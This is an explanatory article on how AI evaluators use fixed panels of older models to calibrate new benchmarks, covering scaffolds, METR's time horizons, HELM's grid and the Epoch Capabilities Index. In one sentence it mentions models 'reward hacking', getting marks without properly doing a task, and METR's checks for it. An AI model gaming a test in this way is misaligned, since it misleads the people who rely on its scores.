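# Fixed panels of historical AI models for calibrating new evaluation methods

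## What an AI evaluation measures and why older models are tested again

A panel of historical models is a standing set of already released AI models on which evaluators run new tests and measurement methods as they appear. These models already have results from earlier methods and have not changed since, so they are not the cause if a new method gives them different scores. Evaluators can therefore estimate how much of a changed score comes from the way they measure and how much from progress in AI.

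An AI evaluation is a set of tasks for a model, together with a rule for marking the results. A benchmark is an evaluation that many people can run on many models to compare them. Two well-known benchmarks are GPQA-Diamond, with 198 multiple-choice science questions, and SWE-bench Verified, with 500 programming problems from open-source software projects. Usage of the two words varies. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for independent testers from a network of nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation" for the set of tasks and notes that other people often reserve the word for the whole activity of testing.

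### The parts of a score

A score such as 77% on a benchmark describes how a particular version of a model did on particular tasks, with a particular test set-up and scoring rule. A change in any of these four can change the score, although people usually quote it as a fact about the model alone.

Developers sell access to models under product names and can change which model a name refers to. A snapshot is a dated version of a model that does not change. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a user asked the company for a snapshot of the fast version of GPT-5, because researchers need a model "whose behavior won't change out from under published results". OpenAI already offered snapshots of GPT-4o and some other models.

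Scores for a fixed version of an open model can still vary, because several companies may run it for their customers and some run it badly. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers and found that every model's score varied with the provider. Some providers cut answers short or returned empty ones. At one provider, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B performed the same at all three levels of reasoning effort because the setting never reached the model. Epoch counted persistent errors as wrong answers, which it does not normally do in its published scores, so the gaps are probably wider than a careful evaluator would report. Still, providers were noticeably worse at serving the recent GLM-4.6 than the established Qwen3, so a test in a new model's first weeks may understate its performance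 relative to an older model whose serving bugs have already been fixed.

Evaluations with the same name can also use different tasks. When OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on SWE-bench Verified, it ran only 477 of the 500 problems because of infrastructure trouble.

The test set-up consists of the prompts, the limits on time and output, the software that runs the test and, in many cases, a scaffold, which is a program that gives the model tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and manages its steps. A model and a scaffold together make an agent. Epoch compared four public programs for running GPQA-Diamond and found that each worded the instructions differently. Their default "temperature", which controls how random the model's choice of words is, ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated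 runs of one unchanged set-up varied about as much.

Scaffolds matter much more. On SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's result by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. According to Epoch, scaffolds make the most difference to weaker models. Older models are mostly weaker, so a new scaffold may change their results more than those of newer models.

The scoring rule can be a short program that picks the chosen letter out of a multiple-choice answer, or a suite of software tests that checks a piece of code. For free text, evaluators often use a second language model as the grader, and their choice of grader can have a sizable effect on scores. The rule also has to cover cheating. METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems can work on their own, checks its results for reward hacks, in which a model gets the marks without properly doing the task.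 Human reviewers then decide which runs to re-score, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If the reviewers became stricter, scores would fall even though the models' behaviour had not changed.

Evaluators also have to decide how much effort to spend on elicitation, which usually means getting the best performance a model is capable of. NAAIMES defines it slightly more broadly, as bringing out abilities at whatever level suits the purpose of the test. METR does its elicitation on a small set of tasks that it keeps separate from the main set. Its staff choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Then they launch six runs of every task in the main set, about a thousand runs. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks per model.

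Elicitation makes models harder to compare. A shared scaffold will suit some models better than others, but if each model gets a separate scaffold, differences in the evaluators' effort affect the scores. NAAIMES advises evaluators to mark all models in the same way and to decide how much else to standardise based on the purpose of the test. Epoch recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the strongest models can do.

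### Floors, ceilings and the time horizon

A test can also be useless for comparing a particular pair of models. If the tasks are far too hard for both, both score near zero, the test's floor. If the tasks are too easy, both score near the maximum, its ceiling. Evaluators call a benchmark saturated once the best models have reached its ceiling and their scores no longer distinguish them. They then need a harder benchmark, and the switch interrupts the record of progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-2, from 2019, and Claude 3.7, from 2025, which are so far apart that an ordinary benchmark cannot meaningfully compare them.

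Their remedy was to measure AI ability in human working time, a scale METR has used since. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, timed skilled people on most of them, and estimated the times for the rest. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times. For each agent, they fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve predicts success half the time. It was two seconds for GPT-2 and about 110 minutes for o3.

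A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and METR says that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) put the historical error bars at about a factor of two in each direction, and reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

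Time horizons also have floors and ceilings, because they still depend on a collection of tasks. Kwa and colleagues had to add 66 tasks, each 1 to 30 seconds long, to measure models from before 2023. At the other end, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even an enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set.

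### Forty on the old test, sixty on the new one

Suppose that last year's best model scored 40 on the standard test of the time, and this year's best model scores 60 on the test that replaced it. The 20-point difference doesn't show whether AI has improved, because the new test may be much easier or much harder than the old one.

Evaluators need to run the same model on both tests. Last year's model is the obvious choice, since it already has a score of 40 on the old test. Its score on the new test divides the 20-point gap into two parts. The difference between its two scores comes from the change of test, and the difference between its new score and the newer model's 60 is the gap between the two models on the same test.

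| Last year's model on the new test | Change due to the test | Difference between the models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −10 | +30 |
| 45 | +5 | +15 |
| 60 | +20 | 0 |
| 75 | +35 | −15 |

If last year's model scored 40 on an old test and this year's model scores 60 on a new one, the apparent gain is 20 points. Running last year's model on the new test shows whether that figure is right. If it scores 30, the new test is harder and the gain is actually 30 points. If it scores 60, there has been no measurable progress. If it scores 75, this year's model is worse, and its higher score came from an easier test.

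This arithmetic is cruder than it looks, because a point on one test may not represent the same improvement as a point on the other. In the second row, this year's model leads by 15 points. If evaluators also gave it the old test, it might score 95 and lead by 55. Each lead would be correct for its own test, but neither would be the definitive measure of progress.

Relying on a single model is risky as well. If the old test's questions were in the training data of last year's model (contamination), its score of 40 was too high. Its score will drop on the fresh questions, and evaluators will wrongly conclude that the new test is harder. The model might also score 1 on the new test, which would put it at the floor. Evaluators would then learn that this year's model is better, but little about how the two tests relate. Using several models of different strengths, preferably from different developers,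 gives some protection against both problems. It also shows whether the change of test affects weak and strong models alike.

The same reasoning applies when the tasks stay the same and evaluators change only the scaffold or the scoring rule.

### Panels, leaderboards and re-tests

A panel is such a group of models, kept fixed so that new tests can be run on it. It differs from a leaderboard, which publicly ranks models on an existing benchmark and adds new models over time. The results on a leaderboard may also come from many different people. Epoch AI takes some of its data from official leaderboards, and says that it has less insight into how those results were produced than into its own and relies on the benchmarks' creators to verify submissions. An old result can stay on a leaderboard for years without anyone running the model again.

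Papers that introduce a new model or benchmark nearly always include a few other models for comparison. Those models can serve as a panel for that one paper, but the next paper may choose different ones, which would leave no series of results on the same models. Re-testing a single deployed model also differs from using a panel. A company might repeat last month's test on a chatbot it uses, keeping the test the same to check whether the developer has altered the model. Using a panel requires assuming that the models have stayed the same, so the people who maintain it have to check for the provider faults that Epoch found. NAAIMES suggests comparing early results with the developer's own scores or other published ones and investigating large discrepancies.

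Evaluators use panels for three purposes. The first, as in the example, is to separate a change of method from a change in capability. The second is to track trends. To support a claim such as the one by Kwa and colleagues that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019, evaluators need to measure models from 2019 on the same scale as recent ones. The third is to find errors in earlier assessments. If an old model does far better on the same tasks with a new scaffold, the people who first tested it probably underestimated it, as did anyone who relied on their results.

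The practice has no settled name. "Panel" is a convenient label, and evaluators mostly just describe what they did. The glossary in the NAAIMES guide defines more than two dozen terms, none of them for a standing set of older models, although the guide does suggest AI baselines as a possible point of comparison. Terminology is still unsettled across the field. In early 2026, the US standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge" and asked the public which terms the field should standardise.

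Real panels are also only partly fixed. One of the most orderly examples is HELM, a Stanford University project that set out to run one list of models on one list of tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but Epoch AI says it may revisit these values. When METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks in January, it produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models that had old ones. Some of the others were no longer available. Kwa and colleagues had the same problem in 2025 with the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. They tested the closest models still available, which OpenAI advertised as equivalent in performance, and plotted the results at the release dates of the originals.

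## Testing every model on every test, as HELM did

The most direct way to make a panel's results comparable is to run every model on every test under the same conditions. Some tests are harder than others, so a model can get a higher average if its results on the hard ones are missing. In the invented example below, each of three models is missing one score, and the brackets show what that score would have been.

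| Model | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test | Average of all three | Average of the two it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (90) | 70 | 44 | 68 | 57 |
| B | 84 | (60) | 36 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 78 | 54 | (18) | 50 | 66 |

A beats B and B beats C on every test, but averaging each model's scores on the tests it took reverses their order. A reader could instead compare each pair using only the tests both models took, but that leaves one test per pair in this example and none for many real pairs. Statistical methods can compare models when many scores are missing, but they need extra assumptions about how the tests relate.

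### HELM's grid of 2022

By 2022, few language models had been tested on the same datasets. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) looked up which datasets developers and other researchers had used to test more than 40 models. The original papers on two major models, Google's T5 and Anthropic's Anthropic-LM, had no test datasets in common. The team found no public results for several other models, such as Yandex's YaLM.

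HELM came from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). It covered 30 models from 12 organisations and 42 "scenarios", HELM's word for a test of a particular task in a particular domain and language. Sixteen were core scenarios, such as answering questions about stories or summarising news. The other 26 tested specific skills and risks, such as reasoning or reproducing copyrighted text. Before HELM, the average model had results on 17.9% of the core scenarios, and HELM raised this to 96.0%. HELM took 4,939 runs, each of one model on one scenario. The runs cost $38,001 for commercial models and used about 19,500 hours of GPU time for open ones.

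Technical problems caused the remaining gaps. Five models did not provide the probabilities that some tests need, and a fault in AI21 Labs' interface prevented two of the company's models from being run on one test. The two models specialised in code also received only about a tenth as many queries as most of the others.

For each scenario, HELM gave every model the same instructions and the same worked examples, usually five, before each question. It also applied the same measures to all of them: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness to changes such as typos, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The team repeated the runs with three different sets of worked examples to see how much the choice of examples mattered. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, the typical difference was under 3 points for 24 of 28 models.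 But on one question-answering test, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored from 38 to 64 out of 100, depending on the examples.

With a common grid, the team could compare every pair of models across all the core scenarios. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was more accurate in over 90% of its comparisons. Anthropic-LM came third, just behind a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA with ten times as many parameters. Both text-davinci-002 and Anthropic-LM had gone through instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Liang and colleagues concluded that this was an efficient way to improve accuracy. The grid makes the conclusion plausible but can't prove it, because the models also differed in other ways and the developers had not published how they did the tuning.

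HELM also found that larger models were consistently more accurate than smaller ones in the same family, but that the number of parameters was a poor guide to accuracy across families. It also compared models of different ages on the same tests. GPT-3, from 2020, was clearly better than T5, and many of the later gains came with Anthropic-LM in December 2021.

HELM published every prompt and every raw answer along with the scores, so a reader can check whether a model got a question wrong or gave the right answer in the wrong format. Other researchers can also apply a new scoring method to the stored answers, even if nobody can run the model any more. Stanford CRFM (2025) described using results from 183 models to estimate the difficulty of more than 78,000 questions.

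### What happened to the original models

The team planned to keep adding models and tests, and at first the grid did grow. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) used results for 37 models from one version of HELM and seven models added in the next. Then Stanford started a new leaderboard, *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), with results for 31 models. It included only one of the original 30, text-davinci-002, and left out GPT-3, T5 and Anthropic-LM.

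The team did not explain why it had dropped models, though some had been superseded, such as AI21 Labs' J1 models, which its J2 models replaced. It said it had dropped calibration because many newer models no longer supplied the probabilities needed to measure it, and a test of information retrieval because it was too expensive. It also left out the simple measures of robustness and fairness because they had followed accuracy closely. The team used one set of worked examples instead of three, and added tests of medicine, law and translation.

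These were reasonable choices for a cheaper leaderboard of current models, but they left text-davinci-002 as the only model connecting the new tests to the original panel. A single model connects them only weakly, as the last section explained. Some tests carried over, so their new scores can be roughly compared with the old ones, although the changes in worked examples and prompts add uncertainty.

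Both versions of HELM ranked models by mean win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins against the others, averaged over the tests. A model's win rate depends on which other models are in the grid. In the invented example, B beats C and loses to A on every test, so its win rate is 50%. Without C it would be 0%, and without A it would be 100%, although B's answers would be the same. Partly for this reason, Stanford CRFM switched to the mean score for its 2025 leaderboard, HELM Capabilities. CRFM also noted that tiny differences in scores could reverse a ranking based on win rates.

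HELM Capabilities had five harder tests, and newer models filled its top ten. Later that year, Stanford picked a group of recent models for a long-document leaderboard because they had done well on HELM Capabilities. Developers had already published some results on long documents, but they had used different versions of the same tests, some of them internal or unspecified, which was much the same problem that HELM had set out to solve in 2022.

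HELM thus produced several nearly complete grids, each good for comparing the models of its day. But the series was weak as a standing panel for calibrating new methods, because each new grid had few models in common with the older ones.

HELM went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers maintain the software as time allows. They still accept repairs and code for notable new models and tests, but not new features. They warn that parts of HELM may stop working as companies change their interfaces or withdraw models. The code and leaderboards stay online, but the leaderboards will get no new results. Other people can still use the software to build their own grid.

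### Is the same prompt fair to every model?

Giving every model the same prompt sounds fair, but a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. Liang and colleagues ran into this problem with multiple-choice questions, which an evaluator can present in several ways. In the joint format, the model sees all the options at once, as in a school exam, and picks a letter. In the separate format, it sees one option at a time, and the evaluator checks which option the model finds most probable. A calibrated version of the separate format also corrects for how probable each option is without the question. Meta's OPT and Anthropic-LM got these results on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science:

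| Format | OPT | Anthropic-LM | Anthropic-LM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 44.6% | 44.4% | −0.2 |
| Separate, calibrated | 58.6% | 55.8% | −2.8 |
| Joint | 30.9% | 69.6% | +38.7 |
| Best format for each model | 58.6% | 69.6% | +11.0 |

The two models score about the same in either separate format, but differ by nearly 39 points in the joint one. All of these comparisons except the last use uniform conditions. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, such results raise "fundamental questions" about when standardisation is fair. HELM also gave five worked examples to T0++, a model designed to work without any. The HELM team recommended that developers state how others should test their models.

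Without uniform conditions, a score may reflect the prompt more than the model. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) gives an example from Google's launch of Gemini Ultra. Google reported that Gemini Ultra scored 90.04% on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and compared this with a result for OpenAI's GPT-4, but Gemini Ultra's score came from a more elaborate prompting method. With the ordinary method, which puts five worked examples in the prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below the 86.4% OpenAI had reported for GPT-4.

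Mai and Liang then tested 25 models themselves with simple, standard prompts and compared the results with the developers' figures. The largest gap was 5 points. All eight closed models in the comparison, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored 1.4 to 5 points lower than their developers had reported. Most of the open models did slightly better than reported. The companies may have chosen prompts that raised their scores, or the standard prompts may have suited their models badly. We can't tell which explanation is right from the scores alone.

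Even Mai and Liang couldn't use exactly the same prompt for every model. Anthropic's interface rejected prompts for Claude 2 that were not in its dialogue format. Claude 3 replied in full sentences, so Mai and Liang had to tell it to answer with a single letter.

Formatting had already been a problem for HELM Lite, where GPT-4 Turbo ranked below GPT-4 because it was worse at following instructions. Liang and colleagues defended the strict marking because a program reading a model's output needs the right format. That makes sense if the test is meant to include following instructions, but on a test of medical or legal knowledge, it underrates a model that gives correct answers in wordy replies.

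The argument for testing each model under its best conditions is that people care what a model can do, and a uniform prompt may hide it. *The language of prompting* (2023) found that prompts that worked well for one model or dataset did not carry over to others. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) compared HELM's fixed prompts with more structured ones, which raised performance by 6% on average and changed the ranking of the models on five of seven benchmarks. Asking models to reason step by step was the most cost-effective method, and more advanced methods added little.

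But measurements of which prompt works best for a model are often noisy. According to *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026), the top-ranked prompt often changes with the evaluation conditions, especially when the budget is small. If an evaluator tries twenty prompts and reports the highest score, that score is partly due to luck. Trying twenty prompts on a new model and two on an old one would also make progress look faster than it was.

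For a panel, the uniform score is the better main result because it is easier to repeat in later years. Evaluators could also report each model's score with its best prompt, provided they try the same number of prompts on every model and choose the best one on a separate set of questions. A large gap between the two scores would suggest that the uniform prompt doesn't suit that model.

Uniform conditions within each test don't solve the problem if the format changes between tests. Suppose an old test uses the calibrated separate format and its replacement uses the joint format, with equally difficult questions. Going by the results above, OPT's score would fall by about 28 points and Anthropic-LM's would rise by about 14. An evaluator who ran only OPT would conclude that the new test was much harder, and one who ran only Anthropic-LM would conclude that it was easier. An evaluator who ran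 both would see that no single correction fits both models.

### Choosing the models

A panel should therefore include models from several developers. HELM tried the multiple-choice formats on six models. On three of the tests, including OpenBookQA, five of the models generally did worst with the joint format, while Anthropic-LM did best with it. Without Anthropic-LM, the team would have had little reason to doubt that the joint format was simply harder. Models from the same family are also likely to share quirks, so adding another one gives less new information than adding an unrelated model. HELM's 30 models belonged to only 16 families, and ten of the models came from OpenAI.

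The models should also differ widely in ability. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scored 52.1% and text-davinci-002 scored 35.0%, while none of the others got above 16%. A harder mathematics test would have put nearly all of them near the bottom of its scale, leaving only one or two useful for working out how the tests were related. A panel meant to last needs some of the strongest models available when it starts, since later tests will probably be harder, and some weaker ones to connect it to older results. A group picked for high scores, like the models on Stanford's long-document leaderboard, is too narrow for calibration, though it was a sensible choice for finding the best model.

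Every model in the panel should be a stable snapshot. Open models are the safest choice because an evaluator can keep a copy of the files. But a panel of only open models may leave out the strongest ones. In 2022, HELM's three most accurate models were all closed or available only through a company's interface. For such models, evaluators should choose dated versions and record when they ran each test, as HELM did. Even then, the HELM team had to assume that the models didn't change during testing. Scores from the papers on GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 are a poor starting point for a panel because, as Mai and Liang point out, those papers used internal versions that outsiders can't test.

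Before choosing a model, evaluators should check that it can take the planned tests. T5 could read only 512 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time, which left little room for worked examples. Test conditions can also exclude newer models. For a December 2025 leaderboard of Arabic tests, Stanford CRFM switched off "thinking", the reasoning that some models do before they answer, and left out every model whose thinking couldn't be switched off.

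If language models grade the answers, evaluators need to keep the graders fixed as well. HELM Capabilities used three models from different developers as graders on one of its tests and averaged their scores, because a grader may favour models similar to itself.

Cost limits the size of a panel. In 2022, running HELM cost $10,926 for AI21 Labs' largest model and $169 for OpenAI's smallest GPT-3 model. Evaluators on a small budget can leave out near-duplicates, such as the middle sizes of a model family, before they give up coverage of a developer or a level of ability.

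## Anchor models and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Few evaluators can afford a complete grid like HELM's, and nobody can run a withdrawn model on a new test. Linking is a cheaper approach that uses models run on more than one test to place results from different tests on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links dozens of benchmarks this way, although most models have been run on only a fraction of them.

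### Linking exams and linking benchmarks

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the Epoch Capabilities Index draws on item response theory, which comes from educational testing and lets examiners compare students who sat exams of different difficulty.

An exam board can link two exams by putting some of the same questions in both. Suppose spring and autumn students both average 60% on the shared questions, but on the rest of their exams, spring students average 55% and autumn students 70%. The two groups seem equally able, so the rest of the autumn exam was probably easier, and the board can adjust the marks to account for this.

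The board can also ask one group of students to sit both exams. If they average 55% on one and 70% on the other, the second exam is easier for that group. But students may learn something from the first exam or be tired by the second, which would make the comparison less reliable.

AI benchmarks rarely share questions, so evaluators mostly rely on shared test-takers, as in the earlier example of running last year's model on this year's test. Models suit this method better than students, who keep learning between exams. A model snapshot doesn't learn from the first test, so an evaluator can give the same snapshot a test written years later.

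Evaluators can also link benchmarks in a chain. If they run models A and B on one benchmark, and B and C on another, they can compare A with C through B even though A and C have no benchmark in common. Each link adds some error, so a comparison between a model from 2023 and one from 2026 is more reliable if some models have been run on both old and new benchmarks.

### A formula for capability and difficulty

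The method behind the index comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. These determine the score to expect from the model on the benchmark:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is σ(0), or 50%. More capable models score higher and less capable ones lower, but the curve flattens at both ends, which gives each benchmark a floor and a ceiling.

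The slope determines how quickly scores rise around the middle. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Capability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

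ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, is better for separating two models that both score near 145 on the index. WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, is useful over a much wider range of models. A fixed panel therefore covers more of the curve for a shallow benchmark like WeirdML than for a steep one like ARC-AGI, on which the older models may all get the lowest score.

Evaluators start with only the scores. A computer looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together come closest to reproducing those scores. The calculation doesn't use models' release dates or the amount of computing power their developers used.

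Item response theory normally works with answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues used each model's average score on a whole benchmark, because question-level results are often unavailable. This let them include many more benchmarks, but it also makes the result depend on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves, for example, would give its questions about twice as much weight in the fit.

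The S-curve is a convenient assumption. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it predicted held-out scores about as well as the S-curve did.

### Why the scale needs two fixed points

The formula depends only on α(C − D), so many different sets of numbers fit the scores equally well. For example, a model with capability 140 has an expected score of 73% on a benchmark with difficulty 130 and slope 0.1, because the product is 1. The expected score stays the same if capability and difficulty both increase by 50, to 190 and 180. It also stays the same if they both double, to 280 and 260, and the slope halves to 0.05.

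The same goes for the whole table of scores. Evaluators can shift every capability and difficulty by the same amount, or stretch them all and shrink the slopes to match, without changing any prediction. The data therefore can't determine where the scale's zero is or how large a point is. Evaluators have to set both themselves and keep them fixed when adding new data, or scores from different years won't be comparable.

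Temperature scales have the same freedom. The Celsius scale originally fixed the freezing and boiling points of water, which were enough to set the zero and the size of a degree. Assigning a temperature to a third point in advance would have been a claim that measurements could contradict.

Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60, o3 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65.

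The published index instead fixes the scores of two anchor models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI describes the scale as arbitrary and chose these values to put scores in a convenient range. Models are probably better anchors than a benchmark because readers have used them. Ho and colleagues suggested reading the scale in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps" for that reason, but warned that people's intuitions about models are often vague.

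When Ho and colleagues used other benchmarks in place of WinoGrande as the anchor, their estimates changed slightly. The choice of anchor would not affect the models' relative positions if pinning only changed the labels on the scale. One likely reason for the change is that their fit included a small penalty on large parameter values, which depends on the scale.

An anchor also has to be a particular snapshot of a model. Anthropic released versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June and October 2024, and the paper put them at 1.81 and 1.97. Suppose someone converts the paper's scale into index points by setting one of these versions at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The same scores then put GPT-4 at 125 if the anchor is the June version and at 119 if it is the October version.

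### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator runs both anchor models on a new benchmark, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 20% and GPT-5 scores 80%. To work backwards from scores to capabilities, the evaluator uses the inverse of the S-curve, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score. It equals −1.386 for 20% and +1.386 for 80%.

The two scores are equally far from 50%, so the difficulty is halfway between the anchors, at 140. The inverse values differ by 2.773 over 20 points, so the slope is about 0.139.

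A new model then scores 90%. The inverse value for 90% is 2.197, and 2.197 / 0.139 is about 16, so the new model is 16 points above the benchmark's difficulty, at 156.

Now suppose that the company serving GPT-5 had improved it without telling anyone, and that it scored 85% instead of 80%. The evaluator still believes that it is a model of capability 150, and attributes the extra marks to the benchmark:

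| | GPT-5 unchanged | GPT-5 silently improved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-5's score | 80% | 85% |
| Estimated difficulty | 140 | 138.9 |
| Estimated slope | 0.139 | 0.156 |
| New model's score | 90% | 90% |
| New model's estimated capability | 156 | 153 |

The new model's score drops by three points even though its answers are the same. The evaluator would see nothing wrong in the data, because a benchmark could have a difficulty of 138.9 and a slope of 0.156.

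The evaluator could check the estimates with a third panel model. If its known capability is 140, it should score 50% on the real benchmark, but the mistaken estimates would predict 54%. This 4-point gap is hard to distinguish from the noise Epoch found when it repeated runs of an unchanged set-up. If several such models all scored below their predictions while GPT-5 matched its own exactly, the evaluator would have better reason to suspect GPT-5.

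The example also shows that a score near the ceiling carries little information. On this benchmark, raising the score from 50% to 55% takes 1.4 points of capability, raising it from 90% to 95% takes more than 5, and raising it from 95% to 99% takes about 12.

In this example, the anchors determine the new benchmark's difficulty and slope, and they also define the units. In the real index, every model evaluated on the benchmark helps determine its difficulty and slope, so one faulty run of GPT-5 matters less. But an error that affected many of GPT-5's scores would still distort the units. If GPT-5's true distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 10% smaller than the data suggested, each point would represent too large an improvement. A model that should be at 160 would appear at about 157, even if all of its own scores were right.

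### The data in the 2025 paper

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about 19% of the 6,802 possible scores, or roughly seven per model. They left out models with three or fewer scores. When they relaxed that rule, most estimates stayed similar, but more models had implausibly high or low estimates.

Epoch ran five of the benchmarks itself, including GPQA-Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, using consistent set-ups. Results for the rest came from other sources, often with different scaffolds for different models. The team left out results from the many scaffolds built specifically for SWE-bench Verified. A model with a specialised scaffold seldom has results on other benchmarks, so it does little to link them, and its score may reflect the scaffold more than the model's general capability.

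Scores that developers report for their own models may also be biased, because developers can choose which results to publish, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and can train models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch relies on its own runs and independent leaderboards to reduce this bias, because their results are published however well the model does. It also sees some evidence that developers of open models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. That would be a problem for panels, because open models are the easiest to preserve.

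Ho and colleagues tested for this kind of optimisation by estimating models' capabilities separately from benchmarks that leading developers had publicly reported and from those they had not. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, less than the gap between o3 and GPT-5. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so the result was not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that the problem is small, partly because a developer can optimise for a benchmark without reporting a score on it.

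Even a modest problem of this kind can matter when someone uses the distances between models as well as their order. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a similar capability scale from 4,605 benchmark scores and used it to estimate how fast AI prices were falling at constant quality. The main estimate was 0.73 log points a year, so prices roughly halved each year. When Zhu removed benchmarks with signs of contamination, the models' ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the estimated price trend moved by 0.49 log points a year because the spacing between models had changed. A stable ranking is therefore poor evidence that a scale is good enough for calibration.

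### Agreement with METR's time horizons

Ho and colleagues checked the capability scale against METR's estimates of models' time horizons, which are measured differently. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon using about 60% of the models with METR estimates, and kept the other 40% to test it. The R² was 0.85, meaning the line accounted for about 85% of the variation.

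The line corresponds to the formula horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), where the horizon is in minutes and C is the model's capability. With the paper's capability estimate for GPT-5, the formula gives about three hours, compared with METR's figure of 2 hours and 17 minutes.

Single benchmarks mostly did worse. GPQA-Diamond had an R² of 0.75, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both results. With so few models, a high correlation can easily arise by chance.

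The 0.85 correlation is good evidence that the index reflects something broader than the quirks of its own benchmarks. It is less impressive than it may sound, because newer models generally do better on both measures, and any two quantities that rise over time will correlate. It also doesn't show that either measure has the right spacing between scores.

METR's time horizons were not among the paper's 38 benchmarks, but Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists them as an input to the index, so nobody can repeat exactly the same check on the current version. Including them should make the index and the horizons agree slightly better, even if neither has become more accurate.

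### The present version and its inputs

The index has grown to 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself and takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards. Scores for the other 14, mostly older benchmarks such as MMLU and WinoGrande, come from developers' own reports. These older benchmarks are far too easy for current models, but they help place the weaker models of 2023. Epoch leaves out models from before that year because it has too few scores for them.

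Epoch first puts the scores on a common scale. Guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test earns 25% on average, so Epoch rescales 25% to zero, and a raw score of 55% becomes 40%. Epoch also adjusts for known errors in a benchmark. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of its Tier 1–3 problems, so Epoch treats 57% as the highest possible score on those tiers, and a raw score of 40% becomes about 70%.

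Epoch has since added a corrected second version of FrontierMath as a separate benchmark. If a model has scores on both versions, only the second counts. This presumably avoids counting much the same problems twice, but it discards the most direct evidence of how the two versions relate. Epoch has to infer this instead from the models' scores on other benchmarks.

When a model has several scores on one benchmark, for instance at different levels of reasoning effort, Epoch uses the highest to capture the upper end of what the model can do. This slightly favors models that evaluators have tested more often, likely the prominent ones, because they have more chances to get a lucky high score.

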